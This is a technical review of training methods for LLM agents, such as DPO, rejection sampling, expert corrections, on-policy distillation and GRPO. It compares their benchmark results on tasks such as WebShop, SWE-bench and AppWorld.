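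Poor labels are only part of the explanation, because the gentler settings used the same kind of labels and did little harm. The value of $\beta$ affects how long DPO keeps pushing. The push on a pair falls to half its initial strength once the preferred action has gained on the rejected one by a factor of

$$3^{1/\beta}.$$

This factor is about 59,000 with $\beta = 0.1$, 9 with $\beta = 0.5$, and 3 with Davinci-Tool's $\beta$ of 1. A whole trajectory can spread a factor of 59,000 over several actions, but in a single-action pair all of it has to come from one action. This may be why $\beta = 0.1$ worked for whole trajectories and ruined the single-step version.

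TP-LLaMA succeeded with the same learning rate as ETO's collapsed run, and Davinci-Tool succeeded with one five times higher, so the learning rate alone doesn't explain the collapse. Both used a larger $\beta$ and went through their pairs once, whereas ETO's standard training went through its pairs three times.

An SFT anchor might also have helped, as it did in Agentic-DPO, where $\beta$ is so small that the preference loss alone barely constrains the model. But TP-LLaMA and Davinci-Tool worked with the plain DPO loss, so an anchor isn't always necessary. None of these papers repeats ETO's failed run with one change at a time, so it remains uncertain how much each cause mattered.

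#### Testing the labels

*Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled test. It compares several methods applied to the same 8-billion-parameter research agent after SFT. Their method, critical step optimisation (CSO), starts from the agent's failed attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests five alternatives at each step and scores them along with the agent's action. Where the agent's action scores badly and an alternative scores well, the software substitutes the alternative and lets the agent finish the task. The two actions become a preference pair only if the agent now succeeds.

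The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 103 questions from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, and on 100 search tasks from XBench-DeepSearch. Step-DPO here means training on pairs from every step, using Claude's scores as labels. IPR estimates the value of each step by running the agent several times from that step onwards.

| Training after SFT | GAIA | XBench-DeepSearch |
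|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 23.0 |
| Rejection sampling | 34.9 | 20.0 |
| ETO | 38.9 | 22.0 |
| Step-DPO | 38.9 | 25.0 |
| IPR | 44.6 | 24.0 |
| CSO | 49.5 | 29.0 |

Step-DPO, which compares single actions, scored exactly the same as ETO on GAIA. Gao and colleagues had also found that DPO on single steps did about as well as ETO. The quality of the labels seems to matter more. When Li and colleagues relied on Claude's scores and skipped the final check of outcomes, they got 4,126 pairs, and the agent scored 43.6% on GAIA. With the check, only 671 pairs remained, but the agent scored 49.5%. Checking outcomes without first filtering by Claude's scores gave 48.5% from 1,967 pairs, so the filter mainly saved effort.

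On the easiest GAIA questions, CSO also kept its gains over repeated rounds, while ETO fell below the SFT agent by the third round. ETO had declined similarly on ALFWorld in the original experiments. Collecting CSO's data took fewer tokens than collecting ETO's because CSO did not need complete expert trajectories.

Checking outcomes raised the GAIA score by about six questions, so the size of the benefit is uncertain even with results averaged over three runs. CSO also relies on a stronger model for its preferred actions. When both actions in each pair came from the agent itself, the GAIA score was 42.7%, still well above SFT but about seven points below the full method. Li and colleagues did not try SFT on Claude's successful alternatives alone, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from the comparison and how much from seeing a better action at the moment the agent went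 wrong.

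## Can supervised training correct the same faults without preferences?

Supervised training can correct much of both faults without preference pairs if its data cover situations that the agent itself gets into or show the results of actions the expert did not take. In one direct comparison, agents that learned to predict those results outperformed agents trained with DPO on the same actions, although the DPO baseline was probably poorly tuned. However, training on the agent's own attempts is not enough by itself. Software agents improved when they copied an expert's corrections of their attempts, but a large agent got much worse when it copied its own successes.

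### Separating the experience from the loss

A preference method usually collects new data about what the agent does and trains on them with a loss that lowers the probability of worse actions. Its gains may come mostly from the new data, and almost any loss might benefit from them. Some earlier results suggest that the data matter more than the loss. SFT produced about nine tenths of Davinci-Tool's gains, and most of Agentic-DPO's improvement on StableToolBench came from SFT on altered examples.

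The methods in the table give the model new experience without preference pairs. In a resettable environment, the developer can restore earlier states.

| Method | What the model learns from | Main fault addressed | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Its own successful attempts | Under-exploration | A reward |
| Salvaging failed expert attempts | Stretches of those attempts that helped | No examples of hard tasks | A reward, stored expert attempts, a resettable environment |
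| Expert corrections | An expert's continuation of its attempts | Compounding error | An expert on call, and a reward for discarding failures |
| Early experience | Results of actions the expert did not take | Ignorance of consequences | Demonstrations, a resettable environment |
| On-policy distillation | A teacher's score for every token it writes | Compounding error | A teacher on call that reveals its token probabilities |
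| Expert trajectories with reinforcement learning | Stored demonstrations and its own scored attempts | Under-exploration | A reward, demonstrations |

### Copying the agent's own successes

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is the simplest of these methods:

1. Clone the expert's successful trajectories.
2. Run the clone on the training tasks.
3. Keep the attempts that succeeded and discard the rest.
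4. Fine-tune on the expert's successes and the agent's.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the new model.

The agent can discover strategies that no demonstration contains, and its own attempts never rely on knowledge that only the expert had. But most of its successes come from easy tasks. Suppose it solves half of the training tasks 80% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. One attempt at each task yields 16 easy successes for every hard one. Making six attempts at each task and keeping at most one success lowers the ratio to just under four to one, but nearly three quarters of the hard tasks still yield no successes.

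*Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (Lan, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in WebShop. The expert, GPT-4, solved only about 35% of the training tasks. After repeated rejection sampling, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 agent still had no solution for about half of the tasks. It often chose a product from the first page of results even when none there fitted. GPT-4 looked at the next page on some of these tasks but then failed for another reason, so rejection sampling discarded its attempts.

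Exploring Expert Failures (EEF) recovers the useful parts of failed expert trajectories. It starts the agent from five evenly spaced points along each expert trajectory. If the agent fails from the beginning but succeeds from a later point, the expert's actions up to that point probably helped, so the agent learns to copy them. If the agent succeeds from one point but fails from the next, the expert probably made a mistake in between. If the agent then succeeds from a later point, the expert must have recovered, and training uses only the actions after the mistake.

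In one attempt, GPT-3.5 clicked on a table lamp when the customer wanted a wall lamp, then went back to the search page. The agent could complete this task from the start but not from the mistaken page, so the step back was worth learning. EEF can supply such recovery examples, which ordinary cloning lacks. Its assessments of expert actions are noisy because it runs the agent only once from each point, so a lucky success can credit an action that made no difference.

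The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. The numbers in the headings are how many expert attempts each dataset contains, including failures.

| Training | WebShop (11,338) | WebShop (2,835) | ScienceWorld (2,120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on all expert attempts | 37.2 | 39.6 | 53.0 |
| SFT on expert successes | 46.4 | 39.6 | 61.0 |
| ETO | 42.0 | 37.8 | 57.5 |
| Rejection sampling, one attempt per task | 52.0 | 38.8 | 61.5 |
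| Rejection sampling, six attempts per task | 53.6 | 41.4 | 62.5 |
| EEF | 58.4 | 46.8 | 68.5 |

EEF and the stronger version of rejection sampling ran the agent equally often, so extra runs don't explain the difference between their results. Adding attempts by GPT-3.5, a weaker expert that cost a thirtieth as much as GPT-4, raised EEF's WebShop scores to 62.0% and 50.0%. On two of the three datasets, copying all of GPT-4's attempts without checking which actions helped did much worse than copying only its successes.

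In Lan and colleagues' experiments, ETO scored below rejection sampling on all three datasets. It had outperformed rejection sampling in the original experiments, in Gao and colleagues' comparison and on the research agent used to test critical step optimisation. Lan and colleagues used an expert that failed much more often, and their version of ETO did not learn from the expert's failures. These comparisons suggest that which loss works better depends on the set-up.

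### Letting an expert take over

Rejection sampling does less to reduce compounding error, because it mostly keeps attempts in which nothing went badly wrong. DAgger addresses this directly by having an expert show what to do in situations the agent has reached. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, adapted DAgger for agents that repair software.

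The student agent begins a task. At a random turn among the first 30, the researchers hand the attempt to an expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without telling it that another model wrote the history. The expert works until the task ends. If the repaired program passes its tests, the researchers train the student on the expert's turns alone. Otherwise, they discard the attempt.

In one example, a program that checks configuration files was ignoring part of a user's settings. The student spent 29 turns rereading the same few files. Claude then took over, found that the code accepted only a single string where the user had supplied a list, and fixed the code. An ordinary demonstration would be unlikely to show how to continue after 29 wasted turns.

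Unlike DAgger, this method produces a finished attempt that a test can check. It also takes less computation, according to Lauffer's post for the data company Scale AI, *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*. The computer reprocesses the whole history only when the models switch, whereas DAgger consults the expert at every turn.

The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from GitHub. The student was a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder that had already cloned 2,000 of Claude's trajectories.

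| Further training | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2 |
| 3,000 ordinary expert trajectories | 36.0 |
| 961 corrections and 961 ordinary trajectories | 39.0 |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 ordinary trajectories | 40.0 |
| With corrections, also copying the student's turns | 31.8 |
| With corrections, keeping repetitive attempts | 36.4 |

With almost the same number of trajectories, the best mixture solved 20 more problems than plain cloning. The same expert produced both kinds of data, and both had passed the same kind of test, so the benefit probably came from differences in the situations the expert acted in.

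The researchers also measured how far the student's histories drifted from the expert's. They used a separate model to turn each history into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the two sets of histories turn by turn. The distance rose sharply between about turns 10 and 30 and kept growing, even though the students in this test had cloned the same expert. This confirms that the mismatch exists, but not that it causes failures, since a student may take a different sensible route.

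If drift is the problem, corrections that begin later should help more. In a small test, takeovers at turns 16 to 30 led to a score of 32.6%, compared with 31.0% for takeovers at turns 0 to 6, a difference of only eight problems.

#### Why the agent's own successes did harm

Lauffer and colleagues also trained students on their own successful attempts, from start to finish. The 7-billion-parameter model's performance changed little, and the 32-billion-parameter model's fell severely. Even with corrected attempts, training on the student's part as well as the expert's removed nearly all of the gain.

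Some students passed every test only after reading file after file in a loop and stumbling on the answer. SFT on such an attempt trains the model to copy every one of those nearly identical steps. The researchers therefore removed attempts that repeated exactly the same action three times in a row or read files at least 20 times in a row. Only 3.6% of the larger model's attempts met either condition, but leaving them in lowered its score from 40.0% to 36.4%.

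They applied the same filter to the student's own successes, so these extreme loops can't explain the harm from training on them. Lauffer suggests that training on such attempts reinforces the model's other bad habits, such as unnecessary file reads. Whatever the reason, the result counts against the simplest form of the rival explanation. The agent's experience helped when an expert supplied the actions for the situations the agent encountered.

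### Trying what the expert did not do

Many environments have no reliable reward, and keeping an expert on call is expensive. Zhang and colleagues use neither in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*. They start from stored expert demonstrations. In each situation the expert faced, their software tries several other actions and records what happens. They use these records in two ways.

In *implicit world modelling*, the model learns to predict the results. If $s$ is a situation, $a$ an alternative action and $s'$ what comes back, the loss is

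$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IWM}} = -\sum_{(s,a,s')} \log p_\theta(s' \mid s, a).$$

In the refund example, the model would learn what the shop's software returns after a refund of both items. In a real example from τ-bench, it learned that calling a tool by a slightly wrong name produces an "Unknown action" error. The model trains on these predictions for one pass and then clones the expert, with the same total number of training steps as plain cloning. *Don't Mask the Environment* also trained a model to predict observations, but only the ones in the recorded sessions.

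In *self-reflection*, the model sees the expert's action, the alternatives and all their results, and writes an explanation of why the expert's choice was better. For example, it might write that a $30 red shirt exceeds the customer's $20 budget while the expert's $15 blue shirt does not. The agent is then trained to write the explanation followed by the expert's action. Like preference learning, self-reflection compares better and worse actions, but it puts the comparison into words and uses the ordinary SFT loss.

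The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. TravelPlanner tests planning multi-day itineraries, SearchQA tests answering questions that require several web searches, and WebArena-Lite tests completing tasks on realistic copies of websites. The SearchQA figures measure overlap with the correct answer, and the other figures are success rates.

| Environment | Cloning | World modelling | Self-reflection |
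|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCL, multi-turn | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| τ-bench retail | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both methods also beat cloning in all eight environments with two other models, of 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. On WebShop, they did better with an eighth of the demonstrations than cloning did with all of them. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, world modelling raised the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate from 63.3% to 78.1%.

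It is less clear that the methods teach an agent to gather information. On BFCL tasks where the user leaves out a necessary detail, self-reflection raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score from 6.7% to 14.7% but lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's from 10.7% to 6.7%. World modelling left the larger model's score unchanged. The alternative actions all branch from situations the expert reached, and the software records only what happens immediately afterwards, but a question to the customer may not help until several turns later.

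#### The comparison with DPO

Zhang and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on preference pairs made from the same records, with the expert's action preferred over an alternative. In another baseline, the model wrote reasons for the expert's actions without seeing the alternatives or their results.

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 47.3 | 80.5 |
| Cloning with reasons not based on results | 25.0 | 74.2 |
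| DPO, best version before collapse | 53.1 | 82.8 |
| Self-reflection | 58.2 | 85.2 |
| World modelling | 58.6 | 85.9 |

This comes closest to directly testing the rival explanation, and partly supports it. The two supervised methods gained about twice as much as DPO from the same exploration. The written explanations seem to have been useful because they drew on the results of the actions, since those written without the results made the agent worse than plain cloning.

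However, DPO training collapsed within tens of steps in both environments, which suggests that its settings were wrong. The baseline's description includes no SFT anchor. The rejected actions were not checked against a reward to confirm that they were worse, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some alternatives also led to success. WebShop's demonstrations came from people who did not always make the best choices. Agentic-DPO had no reward labels either, but it worked well with an anchor and carefully chosen rejected actions.

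The alternative actions were better suited to training a model to predict outcomes than to DPO. For world modelling in ALFWorld, the software chose eight permitted actions at random in each situation, such as examining a drawer when the task was to pick up a book. A model can learn how the environment works from the result, "Nothing happens". But a clone of the expert would rarely choose such an action, so using the same records for DPO would have corrected few real mistakes. Lowering the probability of actions that are already unlikely can also trigger the squeezing effect.

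DPO also never trained on the results of the actions, so the experiment changed both the loss and the information the model received. Even with these handicaps, DPO beat cloning by 5.8 points on WebShop and 2.3 on ALFWorld. The comparison shows that the consequences of untried actions are valuable training data, but not that a well-tuned preference loss would have done worse.

World modelling improved the agent in ALFWorld using random actions rather than the agent's own choices, which is another difficulty for the rival explanation. The agent learned how the environment responds, and it could have learned that from any sufficiently varied set of actions.

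### Scoring every token the agent writes

On-policy distillation also uses a stronger model, but as a marker rather than a demonstrator. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by an AI company, describes the basic method. The student attempts a task by itself. The teacher then reads the attempt and works out how likely it would have been to write each of the student's tokens. The penalty on a token $t_k$ is

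$$\log \pi_\theta(t_k \mid t_{<k}) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(t_k \mid t_{<k}).$$

The average of this penalty over what the student writes is the reverse KL divergence. The training software treats the penalty as a negative reward, so the method uses reinforcement learning techniques, but it needs no measure of whether the task succeeded.

In the earlier example with three tool calls, the SFT model gave the lamp refund a probability of 0.5, the double refund 0.4 and another look-up 0.1. If each call is one token and a good teacher gives them 0.95, 0.01 and 0.04, the double refund gets a penalty of $\log(0.4/0.01)$, or about 3.7. The lamp refund gets a penalty of −0.64, so training makes it more likely. The penalties disappear as the student's probabilities approach the teacher's.

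The teacher scores each token separately, which helps with credit assignment. In Thinking Machines' example, a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The teacher heavily penalized the tokens that began the wrong reasoning but barely penalized the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from that reasoning.

However, the teacher can only score what the student writes. If the student reads the note in the drawer task once in a thousand attempts, a teacher that always reads it will rarely have the chance to reward the student for doing so. Thinking Machines therefore begins with SFT on the teacher's answers, which can introduce behaviour that the student lacks. The teacher also limits what the student can learn, because the penalty doesn't favour strategies that the teacher wouldn't use.

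#### What happens over many turns

*On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that plain distillation works less well for agents because compounding error affects the teacher too. The student's mistakes lead to situations the teacher would rarely have reached. As an attempt went on, the teacher assigned lower and lower probability to the student's words, and 200 steps of training hardly changed this.

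They infer that the teacher's guidance becomes unreliable. The measurement is ambiguous, because a teacher that confidently disagreed with the student would also give low probabilities. In their remedy, the teacher takes every turn at first, and the chance that it acts falls to zero over the first 80% of training. This still raised success rates in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop, with an average relative increase of 25.5% over plain distillation. The smallest student, with 0.6 billion parameters, gained 32.8%. *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026) similarly lets the teacher take over at random, and reports the largest benefits on long tasks.

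A student can also learn by copying a teacher's turns. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with distillation on SWE-bench Verified. In the paper's two versions of DAgger, the teacher writes the action it would take in every situation, and the student learns to copy that action whether or not the teacher was in control. All the trained students in the table had the same 30-billion-parameter teacher. The figures are percentages of the 466 problems the researchers could run.

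| Training | 4-billion-parameter student | 8-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| SFT on the teacher's successes | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| DAgger, teacher finishes the student's attempt | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| DAgger, teacher and student take turns at random | 27.3 | 29.8 |

The version with random turns solved about 20 more problems than SFT with the smaller student and 30 more with the larger one. Distillation started slowly. After about 3,000 training samples, the smaller student solved 13 of a fixed set of 100 problems with distillation and 20 with random turns. Early in training, a weak student working alone rarely gets far enough for good advice to help.

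The researchers also measured drift directly, by checking how much the smaller student disagreed with the teacher in situations the student had reached. Under SFT, the disagreement fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. Under both versions of DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. Further cloning had started to make the student less like its teacher in the situations that matter at deployment, and labels for those situations prevented this.

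DAgger also works with closed models that return only text, while distillation needs the teacher's token probabilities. Neither method needs preference pairs, and the version with random turns doesn't need a reward either.

#### A teacher that already knows the answer

Developers without a stronger model can use self-distillation, in which the teacher is the same model with extra information, such as a successful solution. This can bring back the imitation gap. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) found that showing the teacher a complete successful trajectory could leave the student worse than before training. The teacher rewarded copying the demonstration, which was not always the right decision in the situation the student had reached. The paper instead condenses what happened after a given turn in the attempt into advice about that turn.

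### Adding expert trajectories to reinforcement learning

Expert data can also guide an agent that learns from rewards. Du, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, give each training task a stored expert trajectory, but the agent never sees it while acting. The agent makes eight attempts at a task, and the software scores them. Training then uses the expert trajectory in two ways:

- An SFT loss trains the agent to copy the expert's tool calls and the beginnings of its reasoning. This loss weakens during training, because the expert's calls may be only one of several good solutions.
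- For most tasks, the reinforcement learning update evaluates the agent's attempts as if the expert trajectory had been in the prompt. The rewards still come from the original attempts.

The evaluation with the trajectory in the prompt is a heuristic, because the deployed agent will not have that trajectory. To limit the agent's dependence on the trajectory, the method applies ordinary reinforcement learning to a random 40% of tasks.

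The table shows averages for Qwen3-4B over three tool-use benchmarks. MatchTIR is a form of reinforcement learning that gives credit to individual tool calls.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 25.9 |
| SFT on expert trajectories | 22.7 |
| Self-distillation | 29.2 |
| SFT, then MatchTIR | 32.6 |
| MatchTIR alone | 32.7 |
| PACT | 35.8 |

Cloning alone made this model worse, and cloning before reinforcement learning did not help. The same demonstrations became useful when the agent also learned from its own attempts, but the benefit depended on how the two were combined. On the FTRL benchmark, adding the SFT loss to ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the score from 31.6 to 30.2. When the update also evaluated attempts with the expert trajectory in the prompt, adding the same loss raised the score from 31.9 to 33.2.

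PACT still depends on good demonstrations, and its SFT loss favours the strategies in them. *ATOD* (2026) addresses this limit through distillation, combining a teacher's token scores with task rewards so that the student can improve on its teacher.

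## When does an agent need online reinforcement learning?

Online training is most useful when an agent's own actions lead to situations that the recorded data don't cover, and a program can score the results. Reinforcement learning is the usual method, but preference training and rejection sampling can also use fresh attempts. In the broadest direct comparison, these methods did about equally well on familiar apps, and only an improved form of reinforcement learning was clearly better. Developers often clone an expert first because the agent must already succeed sometimes for online training to work.

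### What fixed pairs leave undecided

Suppose DPO has taught the shop's agent to ask which item the customer wants to return. Customers now send replies such as "the one that arrived late", which the earlier agent never saw because it refunded both items without asking. If the preference pairs came from that agent, none of them covers these replies. Training may still have changed how the agent responds to them, but the loss didn't measure whether the change was an improvement.

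Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, analyse this problem for models that give a single response. They assume that the pairs come from the reference policy, so responses that it rarely gives rarely appear in the data. The reference policy covers another policy $\pi$ with constant $C$ if

$$\max_{s,a}\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} \le C.$$

Global coverage requires this for every policy, while local coverage requires it only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

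They prove that DPO needs global coverage, using an example with three responses. In the shop's terms, suppose the reference policy sometimes refunds the lamp, sometimes refunds both items and never offers store credit. The ideal policy refunds the lamp 90% of the time and both items 10% of the time. Suppose DPO, with $\beta = 0.1$, underestimates the rewards of both refunds by 0.05. Their probabilities shrink by the same factor, $e^{-0.05/0.1}$ or about 0.61, and the remaining 39% goes to store credit. The DPO loss doesn't change, because the ratio between the two refunds is still nine to one. More pairs from the reference policy would not reveal the problem, since none would contain store credit.

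An online method samples from the policy it is training, so store credit would appear in about 39% of its samples. If the reference policy gives store credit a probability of one in a million, the KL penalty on each of those samples is $0.1 \times \ln(393{,}000)$, or about 1.3. That is more than the one point for completing the task, so training would move the agent back toward the reference policy.

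Let $\varepsilon$ be the mean squared error of the learned rewards on the reference policy's responses. The two guarantees on the shortfall from the best policy are

$$\text{DPO: } O(C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}), \qquad \text{online reinforcement learning: } O(C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}).$$

The online method here trains a reward model on the same fixed pairs as DPO and gets no new labels. Its advantage comes from sampling the current policy and keeping the reward model's outputs within a fixed range.

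With rewards of at most 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the guarantee still allows a KL divergence of up to 20. Even a policy that always takes an action the reference policy takes once in 485 million attempts would be within that limit, so $C_{\text{local}}$ can be enormous too.

Song, Swamy and colleagues tested this idea by adding a KL penalty to DPO, computed on fresh, unlabelled samples. On a summarisation task, the penalty raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut its divergence from the reference model by 29%. PPO still had a higher win rate. Fresh samples can therefore help even when nobody scores them, but an agent gains more from a verifier, which can check whether offering store credit works.

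### A preference method that explores

Sampling from the current policy doesn't guarantee that the agent will try anything new. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, construct a case with two actions in which the reference policy hardly ever takes the better one. Online DPO repeatedly samples pairs from the current policy and trains on them, so it may never find the better action. With $\beta = 0.01$, there is a substantial chance that every policy it produces over more than 130,000 rounds scores at least an eighth of a point below the best one.

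Their method, XPO, adds a bonus for exploration. In each round, the current policy produces one trajectory and the reference policy produces another, $\tilde e_i$. A person or a model marks the better of the two as $e_i^+$ and the worse as $e_i^-$. After $t$ rounds, the next policy is the one that minimises

$$\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\pi(\tilde e_i) \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(e_i^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e_i^+)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(e_i^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e_i^-)}\right).$$

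The second sum is the ordinary DPO loss. The first makes the reference policy's trajectories less likely, which moves probability towards trajectories that the policy seldom produces. DPO makes these less likely again if they turn out badly and lose their comparisons, but any that turn out well are trajectories that passive sampling could have missed. The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus.

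Xie and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and leaving out factors of $\log T$, the best policy found in $T$ rounds falls short of the optimum by at most about

$$B\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{T}}.$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model could learn, and $B$ depends on the range of the rewards and on how far those policies can be from the reference policy. The coefficient $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures how well the best possible mixture of data could cover all the policies, regardless of the reference policy. In the two-action example it is at most 2, because data split evenly between the two actions gives that bound. XPO can therefore succeed there in far fewer rounds than online DPO.

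The guarantee requires that the same action always has the same result, so it does not cover conversations with a customer, who may word a reply in several ways. The objective is also hard to minimise exactly. In a small experiment with language models, XPO matched other forms of online DPO with significantly less preference data. XPO shows that exploration and preference learning are compatible, but its bonus rewards unusual behaviour of any kind. That could be costly in a live shop, where the agent would be experimenting with real refunds.

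### How GRPO learns from four attempts

GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, needs neither preference pairs nor a reward model if a verifier can score each attempt. One update for the refund request works like this:

1. Restore the shop's database to the same starting state four times and let the current agent attempt the request each time.
2. Score the attempts. Suppose one follows the clerk's four steps and scores 1, while the other three look up the order, immediately refund the wrong items and score 0.
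3. Compute the average score, 0.25, and the standard deviation, 0.43.
4. Compute each attempt's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_4)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_4)}.$$

   The success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58.

5. Make every token that the agent wrote in the successful attempt more likely and every token it wrote in the failures less likely, in proportion to the advantages.
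6. Sample new attempts from the updated agent and repeat.

Developers often make several updates from one batch of attempts, so the policy moves away from the one that produced them. Let $\rho$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the agent wrote it. GRPO then maximises

$$\min\left(\rho\hat A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\right),$$

which removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once it has changed by a fraction $\epsilon$ in the intended direction. Many versions also penalise KL divergence from a reference policy.

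All four attempts began by looking up the order. The advantages add up to zero, so without length normalization their effects on that shared action would cancel, as they do in DPO. But the original form of GRPO divides each attempt's contribution by its length. If every action has the same number of tokens, the success contributes $1.73/4 = 0.43$ to the look-up and the three failures together contribute $-3 \times 0.58/2 = -0.87$. The agent becomes less likely to look up the order because the failures were shorter. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Explore More, Drift Less* by counting every token equally. They argue that dividing by length gives too little weight to long attempts in which the agent recovers from an error.

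GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same credit, so a lucky guess of "lamp" gets as much credit as a careful question. But the agent keeps serving new customers, and guessing "lamp" fails when the customer wants to return the bottle. Asking works in both cases, so over many groups the updates favour asking. ETO discards the lucky guess because it ties with the expert, and a fixed dataset may contain too few cases to show that guessing is unreliable.

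#### When a group teaches nothing

If all four attempts fail, the average score is 0 and so is every advantage. The same happens if all four succeed, since every score equals the average. Such a group gives no information about which actions to make more likely. The probability that a group of $n$ independent attempts contains both outcomes is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n,$$

where $p$ is the agent's success rate on the task. The table shows this probability for three group sizes.

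| Success rate | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 4% | 15% |
| 5% | 19% | 34% | 81% |
| 30% | 75% | 94% | over 99% |
| 95% | 19% | 34% | 81% |

This is the main reason for cloning first. If cloning raises success on a task from 0.5% to 30%, the share of useful groups of eight rises from 4% to 94%. Larger groups also raise this share, but at a 0.5% success rate, a group needs about 320 attempts to have an 80% chance of being useful.

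Cloning can also hinder the later training. The formula holds only if attempts are independent, but a heavily cloned agent may make nearly the same attempt every time, as the clone in the original ETO experiments did on ALFWorld. Groups of its attempts at a task would mostly be all successes or all failures, whatever the agent's average success rate.

Partial credit is another way to get a signal from failed groups, because an attempt that passes three of five checks then scores higher than one that passes two. Pu and colleagues warn that this can reward progress along a path that never leads to success. They prefer large groups and credit only for complete success. But if only one attempt in a group of 32 succeeds, its advantage is $\sqrt{31}$, or about 5.6, so a lucky attempt can dominate the update for that task.

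### Direct comparisons

#### AppWorld

AppWorld tests whether an agent can do everyday digital tasks, such as sending money to roommates, by writing code that operates simulated apps. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (2025), it has 457 functions across nine apps and only 105 training tasks. The 168 normal test tasks use apps seen in training, while the 417 challenge tasks require Amazon and Gmail, which never appear in training. Automatic tests check that the agent made the requested changes and no others.

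In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B on AppWorld with methods from all the main families. *HyperAgent* (Zhai, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reprints the results, and the table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Training | Normal | Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the benchmark's own solutions | 6.2 | 0.8 |
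| Rejection sampling, one round | 47.9 | 26.4 |
| Rejection sampling, repeated | 58.3 | 32.8 |
| DPO on pairs from a tree search | 57.0 | 31.8 |
| DMPO | 59.0 | 36.3 |
| PPO | 50.8 | 26.4 |
| GRPO | 58.0 | 39.5 |
| LOOP | 71.3 | 45.7 |

LOOP is a form of PPO that compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the others in its group, so it needs no separate network to predict rewards.

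On the normal tasks, repeated rejection sampling, DMPO and GRPO score within a percentage point of one another, a difference of less than two tasks. The gap between PPO and LOOP is far larger. Even LOOP scored only 53.3% when its update treated each attempt as a single unit instead of treating each token separately. Reinforcement learning results therefore vary too much to say simply whether it beats preference learning. On the challenge tasks, GRPO completed about 13 more tasks than DMPO and 28 more than repeated rejection sampling, so online reinforcement learning may have an advantage on unfamiliar apps.

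The first row shows how poorly cloning can work when the demonstrations are unsuitable. The researchers turned the benchmark's reference solutions into agent trajectories. Whoever wrote those solutions probably knew which functions to call, so the trajectories may have left out the searching that an agent has to do. LOOP's agent, by contrast, learned to consult the documentation, make fewer unwarranted assumptions and recover from setbacks. According to the case against cloning, an agent can't learn these skills by copying, although repeated rejection sampling, in which the model copied its own trajectories, worked quite well.

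More recent results are much higher. Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on AppWorld using reinforcement learning and no SFT, and it completed 86.9% of the normal tasks and 67.6% of the challenge tasks. Its score on the normal tasks was more than 50 points higher than before this training. They used large groups, kept the hardest tasks that some earlier work had dropped, and made only one update from each batch. They also kept a KL penalty, because an agent's behavior can otherwise become less varied when it revisits a small pool of tasks.

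This challenges the view that cloning has to come first. Pu and colleagues note that scores for an earlier skill-library method collapsed when training didn't start with SFT, and they blame such failures on too little exploration. But Qwen3-14B had already been through its developers' general training, and it must have completed some of the tasks for the method to work at all. The agent was also allowed more turns at test time, and its base model differs from LOOP's, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to the training method alone.

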